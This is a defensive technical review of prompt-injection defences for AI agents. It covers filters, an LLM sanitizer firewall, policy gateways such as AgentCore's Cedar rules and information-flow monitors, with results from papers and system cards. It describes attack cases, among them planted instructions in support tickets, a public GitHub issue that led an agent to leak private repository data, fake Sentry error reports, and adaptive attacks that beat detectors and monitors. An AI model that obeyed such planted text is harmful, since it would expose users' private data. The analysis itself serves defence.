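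Model Armor did poorly with Gemini even before the attacker adapted. It reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack, public since 2024, only from 30% to 28%. With it, the agent completed 57 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks instead of 72, a drop of about a fifth. Against the search attack, it raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to 22. The test dates from 2025, and Google may have improved the product since. The test also does not show how other vendors' filters would perform.

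PIGuard resisted the attacks best, partly because it also blocked legitimate work. The agent completed barely half as many tasks with it as without a filter. PromptGuard hardly affected either the agent's work or the attacks. As the team notes, it is unclear from these figures how PIGuard would perform with a threshold loose enough for daily use.

The choice of model made as much difference as the filter. An unfiltered agent on GPT-5 Mini resisted the search attack better than an agent on Gemini behind Model Armor. GPT-5 Mini also resisted every static attack without a filter, so a vendor who tested a product on that model with static attacks could have reported a perfect score even if the product had no effect.

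The search attacker received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each try, which makes it easier to find a text that passes. The human contestants did not get this score and did not know which defences were present. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 comparable scenarios, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because hundreds of people worked on the scenarios and the search ran only once on each. The best single contestant who tried all 29 broke 75% of them.

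A few persistent people could considerably raise the contest's success rates per submission, because the prizes rewarded short texts and contestants who had found a working injection kept submitting shorter versions of it. The higher rate with PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash (23.8% of submissions, compared with 9.3% without a filter) therefore doesn't show that PromptGuard helped the attackers.

Many of the successful texts, like the EchoLeak email, did not look harmful or openly try to override the user. Stricter filters would have raised false alarm rates that were already high. The Conflux proof rests on the same ambiguity. Studies of evasion have also found that attackers can often get past guardrail classifiers. Nasr and colleagues tried combining several detectors, and their attacks still got through.

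The researchers did not test designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads untrusted text. Their attack was bound to fail against these designs in most of the selected scenarios. They add that such designs suit a limited set of tasks.

### A firewall that rewrites tool results

A sanitizer might avoid the worst of the trade-off between security and useful work, since it can delete an injection and keep the rest. *Indirect Prompt Injections*, an October 2025 paper from the software company ServiceNow, the Montreal institute Mila and other Canadian institutions, tests this idea with a firewall made of two language models. Both work from written instructions and need no special training.

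The Minimizer examines each tool call before the runtime executes it. It receives the user's request, the tool's description and the proposed arguments, and removes any information that the task does not need. The Sanitizer examines the result after the tool runs. It receives the user's request, the arguments and the tool's output, and gives the agent only a rewritten version of the output, without anything it classifies as an injection.

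On the support desk, the Sanitizer might delete the planted request in variant A. If it missed the request, the Minimizer might still strip the other customers' records from the outgoing email, because a reply about a fault does not need them. Variant B would probably be harder to stop, because a link can pass for part of the fault description in a ticket or part of the fix in a reply. Both components check whether text fits the task, without a reliable record of who wrote it.

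The team tested the firewall on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using the benchmark's standard attack.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Standard detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

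The Sanitizer did far better than the standard detector. It stopped every attack, and the agent completed more of its work under attack than it did with no defence. Without an attack, utility fell by about nine points, though each of the two figures has a margin of error of more than five points. The researchers examined nine tasks on which the agent repeatedly did worse with the Sanitizer. They blamed seven on the agent's mistakes and two on the Sanitizer, which had deleted information the agent needed. They also report that the Sanitizer made no false positives, which is hard to reconcile with those two tasks.

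Adding the Minimizer lowered utility by another 16 points. It brought no measurable benefit because the Sanitizer alone had stopped this attack. The Minimizer might still help when the Sanitizer fails, but the static test could not show that.

The detector reduced task completion more in longer conversations, where one false alarm can ruin a job that takes many steps. On τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service dialogues, it cut the share of completed tasks from 51.7% to 6.9%. With the Sanitizer, the agent completed 59.1%.

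With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 16.3% of cases on Agent Security Bench and 0.3% on InjecAgent, so the results don't quite support the abstract's claim of "perfect security" on four public benchmarks. The researchers attribute most of the 16.3% to the benchmark counting harmless tool calls as attacks.

The defended system processed about half as many input tokens as the undefended one but generated 2.67 times as many output tokens, because the Sanitizer writes out each result again. The attack runs on AgentDojo's Banking and Slack environments took about 56 minutes with the firewall and about 140 minutes with CaMeL.

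### Three stages of attack on the Sanitizer

The ServiceNow and Mila researchers doubted the attack success rates of zero they had measured, so they built a stronger attack with three stages, each used only if the previous one fails. The first stage uses an existing AgentDojo attack. The second uses seven templates that disguise the injection as harmless information, sometimes next to an obvious decoy. In the third, a language model revises the injection up to ten times, using information about the defence and feedback from its earlier attempts.

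They ran this attack in the Slack environment against the Sanitizer and against PromptArmor, an earlier defence. PromptArmor asks a language model to identify injected text, then deletes the matching passages from the tool result. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Existing attack | Disguised templates | Adaptive attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
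| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

The middle columns give the additional successes at each stage. In the paper's caption, these are numbers of attacks, but the total is a rate. If all of them are counts out of Slack's 105 cases, the totals would be about 72% and 29%, and the comparison would be much the same.

Most of the successful attacks on PromptArmor used prewritten templates, so defeating it did not require an adaptive attacker, and a different static test would have exposed the weakness. The researchers think the Sanitizer resisted better because it rewrites the whole result and does not depend on spotting the exact words of an injection. That is plausible, but they compared complete products with different instructions, so they did not isolate the cause.

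They describe the Sanitizer as strongly robust, but a 30% failure rate is high for a support desk that anyone can write to. That rate is probably closer to a minimum than a maximum, because the adaptive attacker had ten revisions, whereas the search attack of Nasr and colleagues had up to 800 queries.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

The same researchers also found faults in the benchmarks. Some faults make defences look better than they are and others make them look worse, so readers cannot correct for them by discounting all the figures.

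AgentDojo's scoring code sometimes marks a completed task as a failure. In one Slack task, the agent has to summarize an article and send the summary to a colleague. The code checks that the colleague's inbox contains exactly one new message, so an agent that sends two fails even if one of them is the right summary. After researchers corrected this scoring and repaired the cases in which planted text had overwritten task data, the same undefended GPT-4o agent's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

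Agent Security Bench had a more serious problem. It lets the agent choose its tools, then adds the attacker's tools to the selection and counts an attack as successful when the agent uses one. A real attacker would have to persuade the agent to pick the tool. When *Indirect Prompt Injections* removed this forced addition, attack success without a defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The benchmark's utility score is also weak, because its tools return fixed answers regardless of the arguments and a model can get full marks by calling every available tool.

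InjecAgent does not measure utility. The researchers advise against using it or the Agent Security Bench figures in future work. They recommend a corrected AgentDojo with stronger attacks instead.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even an accurate success rate for one attempt is a poor measure of how likely an attacker who can try again is to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

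Claude Opus 4.5's rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred rise more slowly than this formula predicts. With p = 0.047, the formula gives about 38% at ten attempts (1 − 0.953^10) and about 99% at a hundred (1 − 0.953^100).

The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the scenarios, and attacks never succeeded on the other 37%, the average success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt (0.63 × 7.5%), 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, close to the measured figures. Three measurements are too few to confirm this explanation, and similarities between the attacks could produce the same pattern. The example still shows why an average can mislead, since an attacker would have even odds of succeeding on a vulnerable scenario within about nine attempts.

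Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to coding environments with adaptive attackers, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* traces them to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, its published report on safety tests, Gray Swan collected attacks from a public contest and kept those that worked on several models. The attacks were therefore strong, but nobody had tailored them to Opus 4.5. The benchmark also has a combined version that includes jailbreaks, so the figures may not describe data-channel injection alone.

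In the card's coding test, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 0.3% of single attempts on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it acts. When the attacker had 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 10.0%. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been about 45%.

### Newer models in the 2026 system cards

Models have become much harder to attack since then. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 drops the old Gray Swan benchmark because recent Claude models had nearly perfect scores on it. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Gray Swan built it with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers.

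| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63.0% at 100 | 38% and 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer Gray Swan | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |

The top row comes from a different set of attacks, so the drop from 4.7% to 0.2% is not an exact measure of progress. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also needs some care, because Anthropic published it. Anthropic does say that it tested its own models without additional safeguards, while other companies' public services may have included some.

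The adaptive coding test in the same card has 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 with thinking, 0.56% of all attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, that number would have been about 27. This is more direct evidence that vulnerability clusters in particular tasks.

Opus 5's 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) cannot be compared directly with the 10.0% that Opus 4.5 scored with 200 attempts, because the test became harder between the two cards. A fair comparison needs figures from the same version of the test. On the July version, the attacker broke 13 scenarios with Opus 5 and 23 with Opus 4.8, the model just before it.

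Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. Its summary warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. The cheaper Haiku 5.5 came close to Anthropic's leading models in adaptive coding and computer-use tests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It was weaker than the larger models on a Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when it operated a computer through its graphical interface.

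Buyers cannot easily make such comparisons across developers. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports prompt injection results for only one kind of use, tested with already known attacks.

### The case for filters as one layer

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Anthropic's tests suggest how much protection a detector can add to a model that already resists injection. The company's probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction, much as an agent firewall does.

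In the coding test in Anthropic's July card, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 without thinking from 17.4% to 4.1%. The number of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once fell much less, from 38 to 26 of 40. The probes therefore hinder an attacker who can make 200 attempts less than the rate per attempt suggests. With Opus 5, the probes cut the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4, but with Mythos 5 the number rose from 8 to 11, perhaps by chance. The attacker in this test had trained on earlier models, and one who trained against the probes might do better.

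Results for older models show the same limit. VentureBeat reports that an attacker given 200 attempts at Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. How much safeguards help depends on their quality. Anthropic reports that in a test of its browser agent on Opus 4.5, the old safeguards lowered attack success only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. Those safeguards included standing instructions as well as a classifier, so the improvement can't be attributed to the classifier alone.

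A filter on incoming text may work better alongside a check on outgoing actions. Anthropic's auto mode combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In browser tests with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each, it cut successful attempts on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. No attack succeeded against Opus 5, but with 129 scenarios, the true share that can be broken could still be around 2%. Anthropic argues that an attack has to beat the two layers independently. This argument is stronger than the case for adding more text filters, because the second classifier judges what the agent is about to do. However, both layers are still models that an attacker can study.

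Filters also produce alerts, a benefit that attack success rates leave out. Even a filter that catches only half of what it should can be worth having if someone reads the alerts, because an alert can cut short a series of attempts. Suppose each attempt on the support desk has a 4.7% chance of success, the filter flags half of the failed attempts, and staff block the sender at the first flag. The attacker then succeeds before the block only about 9% of the time, compared with 63% for someone who can make a hundred attempts undisturbed.

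This calculation assumes the attacker has one identity and practises on the live system. But anyone can open tickets under new names, and a serious attacker can also subscribe to the same filter and test attacks on it privately, so the company receives only the version that gets through.

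## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: rules that judge one call at a time

A gateway with fixed rules checks who is calling, which tool they want to use and with what arguments. It doesn't have to classify text as an attack, so rewording a ticket helps an attacker only if it changes the call. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a useful example because AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents its rules in detail. AgentCore's original rules evaluate each call by itself. Since August 2026, customers can also write rules about earlier calls in the same session. These help when permissions must change during a job, but they don't identify who wrote the data in a call.

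### From a tool call to a decision

AgentCore is a platform for running agents, and its Gateway relays their MCP calls to tools. Its policy feature lets customers attach a set of rules to a gateway. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway intercepts each call outside the agent's code, so the rules apply the same way no matter how a developer built the agent. Customers can write the rules in Cedar, an access control language that AWS open-sourced in 2023.

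Suppose the support desk gets a fourth tool, process_refund, and an employee's agent requests a refund of $450. AWS describes the steps for a call like this:

1. The gateway receives the tool's name and arguments, along with a login token that identifies the employee.
2. It turns them into a Cedar request with four parts. The principal is the employee, the action is the tool, the resource is the gateway itself, and the context holds the arguments. Other facts in the token, such as the employee's role, become tags on the principal.
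3. The policy engine compares the request with every rule. Some rules permit calls and others forbid them.
4. The gateway passes the call on only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. A policy engine with no rules refuses everything.

A rule for the refund tool could look like this, with the gateway's long identifier shortened:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
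  action == AgentCore::Action::"Desk___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"support-gateway"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("team") &&
  principal.getTag("team") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

It lets anyone on the support team refund up to $500. In a similar example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated limit is $500 or less, but the rule mistakenly permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

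The slip is harmless, but it helps explain what Cedar's formal guarantees cover. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), AWS built a mathematical model of the engine, proved properties of it and tested that the actual program matches the model. This is good evidence that the engine applies rules as written, but it can't show that a rule expresses what whoever wrote it wanted, or that the rule's inputs are enough to tell a safe call from a dangerous one.

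### What fixed rules do well

Text planted in a ticket cannot make the gateway approve a $5,000 refund, because the engine only compares the amount with a limit and does not interpret the ticket. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) notes that the gateway also records each decision in an audit log. Investigators can use the log to see which calls the gateway allowed.

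*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a research gateway that works on similar principles. Users sign each message with a secret key, and the gateway accepts a tool call only if it can link the call to a recent signed message. The gateway releases access keys only after it has authorized a call, and it keeps them off the machine that runs the agent so that an attacker who takes control of the agent can't steal them.

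Without the gateway, the fully evaluated models refused between 38% and 100% of the eight attack scenarios, and the most expensive of the 15 models refused only half. With the gateway, no attack succeeded on any model. Kodathala designed the system, the scenarios and the policies, so the perfect score is less informative than the fact that the outcome no longer depended on the model. In AgentDojo's banking environment, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

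Identity checks help most when the attacker and the user are different callers, such as when a stranger in a shared chat claims to be the owner. In data-channel injection, the employee's agent makes the harmful call with the employee's own token. Kodathala acknowledges that only the limits on arguments and call rates restrain the agent in that case.

### What a rule can know about earlier calls

A plain Cedar rule in AgentCore cannot use the employee's request, the ticket or the model's reasoning. AWS's *Schema constraints* lists the call's arguments as the only context, apart from a special provision for guardrails. AWS's newer *Policy authoring guide* adds the time of day. The engine returns the same decision for the same authorization request at the same time of day, whatever the agent did before.

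AWS describes these checks as "stateless by design" in *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. This makes the rules easy to audit, because an auditor does not have to consider every possible history, but it also leaves gaps. In an example from AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an agent approves an insurance claim and rejects it seconds later, and both calls pass. In another, an agent makes dozens of permitted trades that together exceed the firm's risk limit.

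AWS therefore released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events in a session. For each call, the gateway records the request and then either the response or an error, each with the caller and the arguments. The response record also includes the tool's output. A rule can check whether a matching event occurred within a time window, count such events, add up their amounts, or check whether a condition has held since an earlier event.

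An example policy in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lets an agent transfer money only to an account number that an earlier lookup returned. On the support desk, a similar rule could allow send_email only to an address that read_customer had returned in the same session. That would stop variant A if the outsider's address isn't in the customer database. But in the *MATRA* scenario, the attacker is a customer. If the planted text makes the agent look up both the attacker's record and the victim's, the attacker's address passes the check, and the rule doesn't limit whose data the email contains.

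Because the rule only compares values, it can establish that the recipient's address also appeared in a lookup result, but not that the agent took it from there. This may be good enough for an account number, because the source doesn't matter if the number is correct. In variant B, the rule would have to check who supplied the link, but Dogwood's standard event fields don't include the author of an argument. If a tool returned a ticket's author in its output, a rule could check whether the session had read a ticket from an outsider. The gateway still couldn't identify which words in the email came from that ticket.

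According to AWS's documentation, AgentCore's rules can use session history but not the provenance of an argument. Buyers considering gateways from Google, Microsoft or Palo Alto Networks should ask about history and provenance separately, because a product can keep a full history of calls without tracking who wrote their contents.

AgentCore rules can also use the output of a classifier, such as a score for how much a text resembles a prompt attack. The engine applies the rule's threshold exactly, but the score has the same weaknesses as any other injection filter.

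Rules that depend on earlier calls are also harder to write correctly. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an AWS example with a $5,000 cap on transfers. An agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. The two rules differ by one word. The automated analysis available for plain Cedar also doesn't work on rules with temporal conditions, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

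### The GitHub demonstration

In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which shows how a series of permitted calls can leak data. GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone with an account can usually open an issue to report a problem with a public project. The demonstration used GitHub's official MCP server and an agent with access to all of one user's repositories. An attacker had opened an issue in the user's public repository and planted instructions in it.

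The user asked the agent to look at the open issues. It then made three kinds of call:

| Call | Why a per-call rule permits it |
|---|---|
| Read an issue in the public repository | Anyone may read it |
| Read the user's private repositories | The user owns them and gave the agent access |
| Open a pull request in the public repository | The user may propose changes to the project |

A pull request proposes a change to a project's files, and on a public repository anyone can read it. This one contained information from the private repositories, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad. GitHub's server had worked as intended, and every call had valid credentials.

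Cedar's proofs would not have helped, because the engine would have applied the rules correctly to each call. A trust boundary for data needs a rule about where data may go and a way to track where it came from. Cedar can express rules precisely and apply them reliably, but rules about tools and users don't control where private data goes.

A company could have prevented the leak by giving the agent access only to the public repository. That works well for an agent with one narrow job, but a developer who wants help with both public and private projects would need to keep changing its access. Invariant Labs suggested a rule that limits each session to one repository. This would have stopped the agent from reading the private repository, but it would also block any legitimate task that involves two repositories.

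### A monitor with two bits of memory

A less restrictive monitor can let the agent read everything and refuse only the last step. It needs two bits of memory, U for "has read untrusted data" and P for "has read private data". Both start at 0:

- When the agent reads text that outsiders can write, the monitor sets U to 1.
- When the agent reads private data, the monitor sets P to 1.
- When the agent asks to write somewhere public, the monitor refuses if U and P are both 1.

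Neither bit returns to 0 during the session. In the GitHub demonstration, reading the public issue sets U, reading the private repositories sets P, and the monitor then refuses the pull request. It does not need to recognize the planted instructions, and the order of the two reads makes no difference.

Now suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported in a public issue. The agent reads the issue, checks a private repository to see how the company uses the faulty function, and prepares a public pull request that contains nothing private. The monitor refuses this pull request too, because the sequence of calls is the same. On the support desk, read_ticket sets U and read_customer sets P, so the monitor would refuse every email to a customer once the agent has called both.

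Biba's rule would be stricter still, since the untrusted read alone would block any high-trust action. The two-bit monitor lets the agent answer a public issue publicly as long as the agent has not opened anything private, but it therefore protects less against tampering. If the support agent replies to a ticket without looking up the customer, P stays at 0 and the harmful link in variant B goes out.

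AgentCore could probably enforce the two-bit monitor. AWS's examples include one rule that forbids a call after an earlier event and another that requires two earlier events, so a customer could combine them to forbid public writes after both kinds of read. The combined rule would use two of the three temporal operators that AWS allows per rule. It should check for read requests rather than responses, because the gateway records a response shortly after the call finishes and might allow a quick public write before then. The customer would also have to define which tools and repositories count as private, untrusted or public.

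The bits would last only as long as the gateway's history. A condition can look back at most 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, but older text may still be in the agent's context. The software that calls the gateway supplies the session identifier, and a new identifier starts an empty history. AWS warns that a call limit based on this history is "not a security control against a determined caller". This weakness matters less if trusted code assigns the identifier and changes it only when clearing the agent's context. If the agent can choose its own identifier, planted text might lead it to switch to a new one just before the public write.

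Meta published the same basic idea in October 2025 as the Agents Rule of Two. Under this guideline, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy input
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three properties, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check, unless the agent can start over with a fresh context. U and P correspond to properties A and B, and a public write is one form of C. The Rule of Two applies to what the agent can do, so a company can enforce it before the session starts by withholding a tool. The monitor tracks what the agent reads during the session, so the agent keeps all three abilities until it has used the first two.

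Property C is also broader than the monitor's ban on public writes. After an agent has read a hostile issue, the monitor would still let it delete a private repository, since nothing becomes public. Even the full rule leaves some harm possible. Simon Willison objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can be dangerous together even without private data, and variant B is an example.

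### Why the monitor also refuses honest work

More memory and better rules could reduce wrong refusals, but a result by the computer scientist Fred Schneider explains why they cannot remove the problem. *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that observe the steps of a single run and stop it when the next step would break the policy.

Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a condition that any violating run breaks irreparably at a definite point. Formally, let σ be a run and σ[..i] its first i steps. A condition is a safety property if, for every run σ that violates it, there is some i such that every continuation of σ[..i] also violates it. "No public write after both kinds of read" is a safety property because the write itself breaks it. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not, because an unfinished run could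 always produce the answer later.

The absence of information flow is not a safety property because it depends on more than one run. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a standard definition, noninterference, in 1982. In its simplest form, noninterference requires that what the public can observe stays the same when only the private data changes. Checking this means comparing what the agent did with what it would have done if the private data had been different.

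Suppose two agents each read a private file stating whether a product launch is late, then post a public reply to an issue. Agent X posts "Thanks, noted" if the launch is late and "Thanks, we'll look" if it is on time. Anyone who knows this can tell from the reply whether the launch is late. Agent Y always posts "Thanks, noted", so its reply reveals nothing about the launch.

If the launch is late, X and Y produce the same run: both read the file and post "Thanks, noted". A monitor that judges only this run must treat them the same way, so it either allows X's leak or blocks Y's harmless reply. The two-bit monitor blocks both if the agent has also read an untrusted issue. It enforces a stricter condition than the one the company cares about, so it also blocks some honest work.

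Schneider's theorem covers monitors that only observe one run and can only stop it. MELON runs the agent twice, so the theorem does not apply to it, although adaptive attackers still beat it. A monitor can also make fewer wrong refusals by enforcing a finer safety property. FIDES and ROPE do this by putting trust labels on individual values, and Progent changes the rules as a task unfolds.

### Per-call grants and session budgets on real servers

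*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) measured this trade-off by comparing three kinds of control on working MCP servers. The experiment used fixed sequences of calls instead of letting a model choose them, so its results apply to the controls, not to any model's resistance to injection.

Per-call grants, much like Cedar rules, permit particular tools to act on particular targets. Once the agent has read secret data, a session budget restricts where it may send anything, much like the two-bit monitor with only the P bit. With handles, the agent receives a reference to a secret instead of its text. It can ask the runtime to pass the secret on, and the runtime checks whether the destination may receive it.

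| Control | Honest workflows completed, out of 6 | Forbidden transfers or writes stopped, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Per-call grants | 6 | 1 |
| Session budget | 2 | 6 |
| Handles | 6 | 4 |

These counts come from Liu's list of outcomes and leave out one test that applies only to handles. Liu chose the workflows to expose particular differences, so the counts don't estimate how often each control would fail in practice.

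Per-call grants stopped only the write to a file that the agent had no permission to change. When the destination was permitted, they let the secret through as an ordinary argument, as if there were no control, because a grant to send text to a web service does not depend on what the text contains. The GitHub leak was the same failure under less controlled conditions.

The session budget stopped the secret from leaving, but it also blocked an unrelated note that the agent tried to send after reading the secret, and it blocked copying the secret to a private file where it was allowed to go. The two failures in its column involved a secret with a missing or incorrect label. Handles failed in the same two cases because both controls rely on someone labeling the data correctly. Per-call grants also let the secret through in those cases, but correct labels would not have changed that because per-call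 grants don't use them.

Handles look best in the table, since they allowed all the honest work and stopped half of the forbidden transfers. They fail when the agent knows the secret from somewhere else, because it can then send the text without using the handle. They also suit only tasks where the agent can pass data along without reading it. A support agent can attach an invoice through a handle, but it has to read the fault description to write a fix. In one of Liu's tests, the runtime refused to show classified text even when the user had a legitimate reason to see it.

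Liu's own runtime, HCP, was among the systems tested. A separate, simpler gateway that enforced the same checks produced the same outcomes in these workflows, so the results probably do not depend on anything specific to HCP. The simple version of per-call checking added only 0.03 to 0.10 milliseconds to a file copy that took 2.28 milliseconds without it.

In another experiment, Liu gave live models tasks from AgentDojo. The model gpt-6.1-sol never attempted the attacker's goal, although the planted text reached it in 141 of 144 sessions. DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-pro carried out four attacks with no control in place, while the gateway and HCP blocked all ten harmful calls it attempted under them. These attacks required calls outside the agent's permissions, which is where per-call grants work best.

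The grants reduced useful work even without attacks. In a follow-up with three other models, agents completed 68 of 69 clean tasks with no control, 60 of 68 behind the gateway and 59 of 67 under HCP. Liu derived the grants from the benchmark's own solutions, so they fitted the tasks better than rules a company would have to write in advance. In the first experiment, many of the calls the grants refused differed from the expected ones only in a date, a title or the name of a chat channel.

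Liu reports that 97% of refused write calls were substantive deviations rather than formatting differences. Some of these may still be reasonable, because an agent can sensibly choose a different meeting title from the one in the benchmark's solution. A company with rules this strict would need a way for employees to approve such calls.

### NetInjectBench: blocked writes and exposed reads

Fixed rules can also fail when the company restricts the wrong tools. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help engineers run computer networks. The agent receives a task and text such as a ticket, an alert or a log, then chooses one of six simulated tools. In the attack cases, the text contains direct orders or false claims that a manager or vendor has approved a change.

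The team ran 80 attack scenarios on each of three small models, for 240 attack cases. It also ran ten scenarios in which a network change had genuine approval on the same models, for 30 cases.

| Defence | Unsafe actions in attack cases | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| Spotlighting | 18.3% | Not tested |
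| Second model call to judge the action | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Static allow-list | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 30 of 30 |

The static allow-list allowed every attempt to read the network's internal layout, information that could help an intruder. The benchmark has only 12 such cases, and they account for all 12 unsafe actions behind the allow-list's 5%. It also blocked every approved change.

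Both failures follow from how the team set up the list. The team removed the tool that changes the network's configuration and left the other five available without conditions. Also removing the tool that reads the layout would have stopped the 12 leaks, but engineers could then no longer use it for legitimate work. The result shows the risk of judging tools only by whether they can change something, but it doesn't prove that every allow-list exposes private data.

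The last defence in the table compares each proposed change with an approval record from a separate system. The tool, device and change must match the record, the maintenance window must be open, and the record must have a request number. A claim of approval in a ticket has no effect. In a further test without a model, the check allowed ten valid changes and refused 90 that had at least one wrong or missing detail.

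The check's perfect score on the attacks was nearly guaranteed, because none of the attack cases had a matching approval record and the team assumed that attackers could not forge one. It also blocked no approved changes, which is the more useful finding. AgentCore supports a similar rule based on session history. One AWS example permits a sale of shares only if the same number of shares of the same stock was approved within the previous hour. This works for actions that someone approves in a structured record, but a reply to a customer has no such record unless an employee reads the draft.

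Shayoni and colleagues tested models with seven or eight billion parameters, so the 82.5% is a poor guide to current leading models. Because each test ended after one tool call, the benchmark also can't show how a harmless read might lead to a harmful call later in a session, the sequence that made the GitHub leak possible.

### Calls that never reach the gateway

Many agents can also act without going through the gateway. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes that had their own tools for running commands, opening files and using the web. When those tools were left on alongside the gateway, the model used them for the sensitive action and the gateway never received a request.

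Coding agents are especially exposed to this problem because they need to run commands on a developer's computer. In 2026 the term "agentjacking" came into use for an attack on these agents through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use Sentry usually publish the key that visitors' browsers use to submit errors, so an outsider can submit a fake error that contains instructions. If a developer asks an agent to fix recent errors, the agent has good reason to read the fake one. The read may pass through a gateway as an ordinary permitted call. If the agent then runs a harmful command through its built-in terminal, the gateway can't block it because the command doesn't pass through the gateway.

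Kodathala recommends turning off any built-in tool that duplicates one behind the gateway and blocking the agent's other network connections. For a coding agent, this means sending terminal commands through the gateway too. A per-call rule would then have to judge whether each command is safe from its text. But a command that installs a package can look the same whether the developer wanted the package or the agent took the command from an error report.

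## Progent: permissions that change during a task

A per-call rule can't determine whether a developer wanted the agent to install a certain package, because that depends on the task. A company could write separate rules for each task, but many tasks need permissions that nobody could predict from the request. Rules fixed at the start are either too strict for the agent to finish the job or permissive enough to let an attack through. Progent, a research design from the University of California, Berkeley, and two other universities, lets the rules change while the agent works. This is difficult to do safely because the agent learns what other permissions it needs from emails, tickets and web pages, where attackers also plant instructions.

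### A permission that nobody could foresee

*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in a recent email. A policy based on this request would let the agent search the user's mail and make a booking. But Bob's email turns out to link to a Drive document that contains the real booking details. The policy doesn't cover Drive and can't be expanded during the task, so the agent can't open the document.

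A looser policy could allow Drive in every task that starts from an email. The agent would then finish this booking, but a hostile email could also make it open private files during unrelated tasks. The right policy can't be chosen from the request alone, because it only becomes clear that the agent needs Drive once it has read Bob's email.

### Conseca: a policy for each task, written in advance

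The example is partly a criticism of Conseca, a design that Tsai and Bagdasarian developed at Google and described in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025). Tsai is also one of the researchers behind the Airbnb example.

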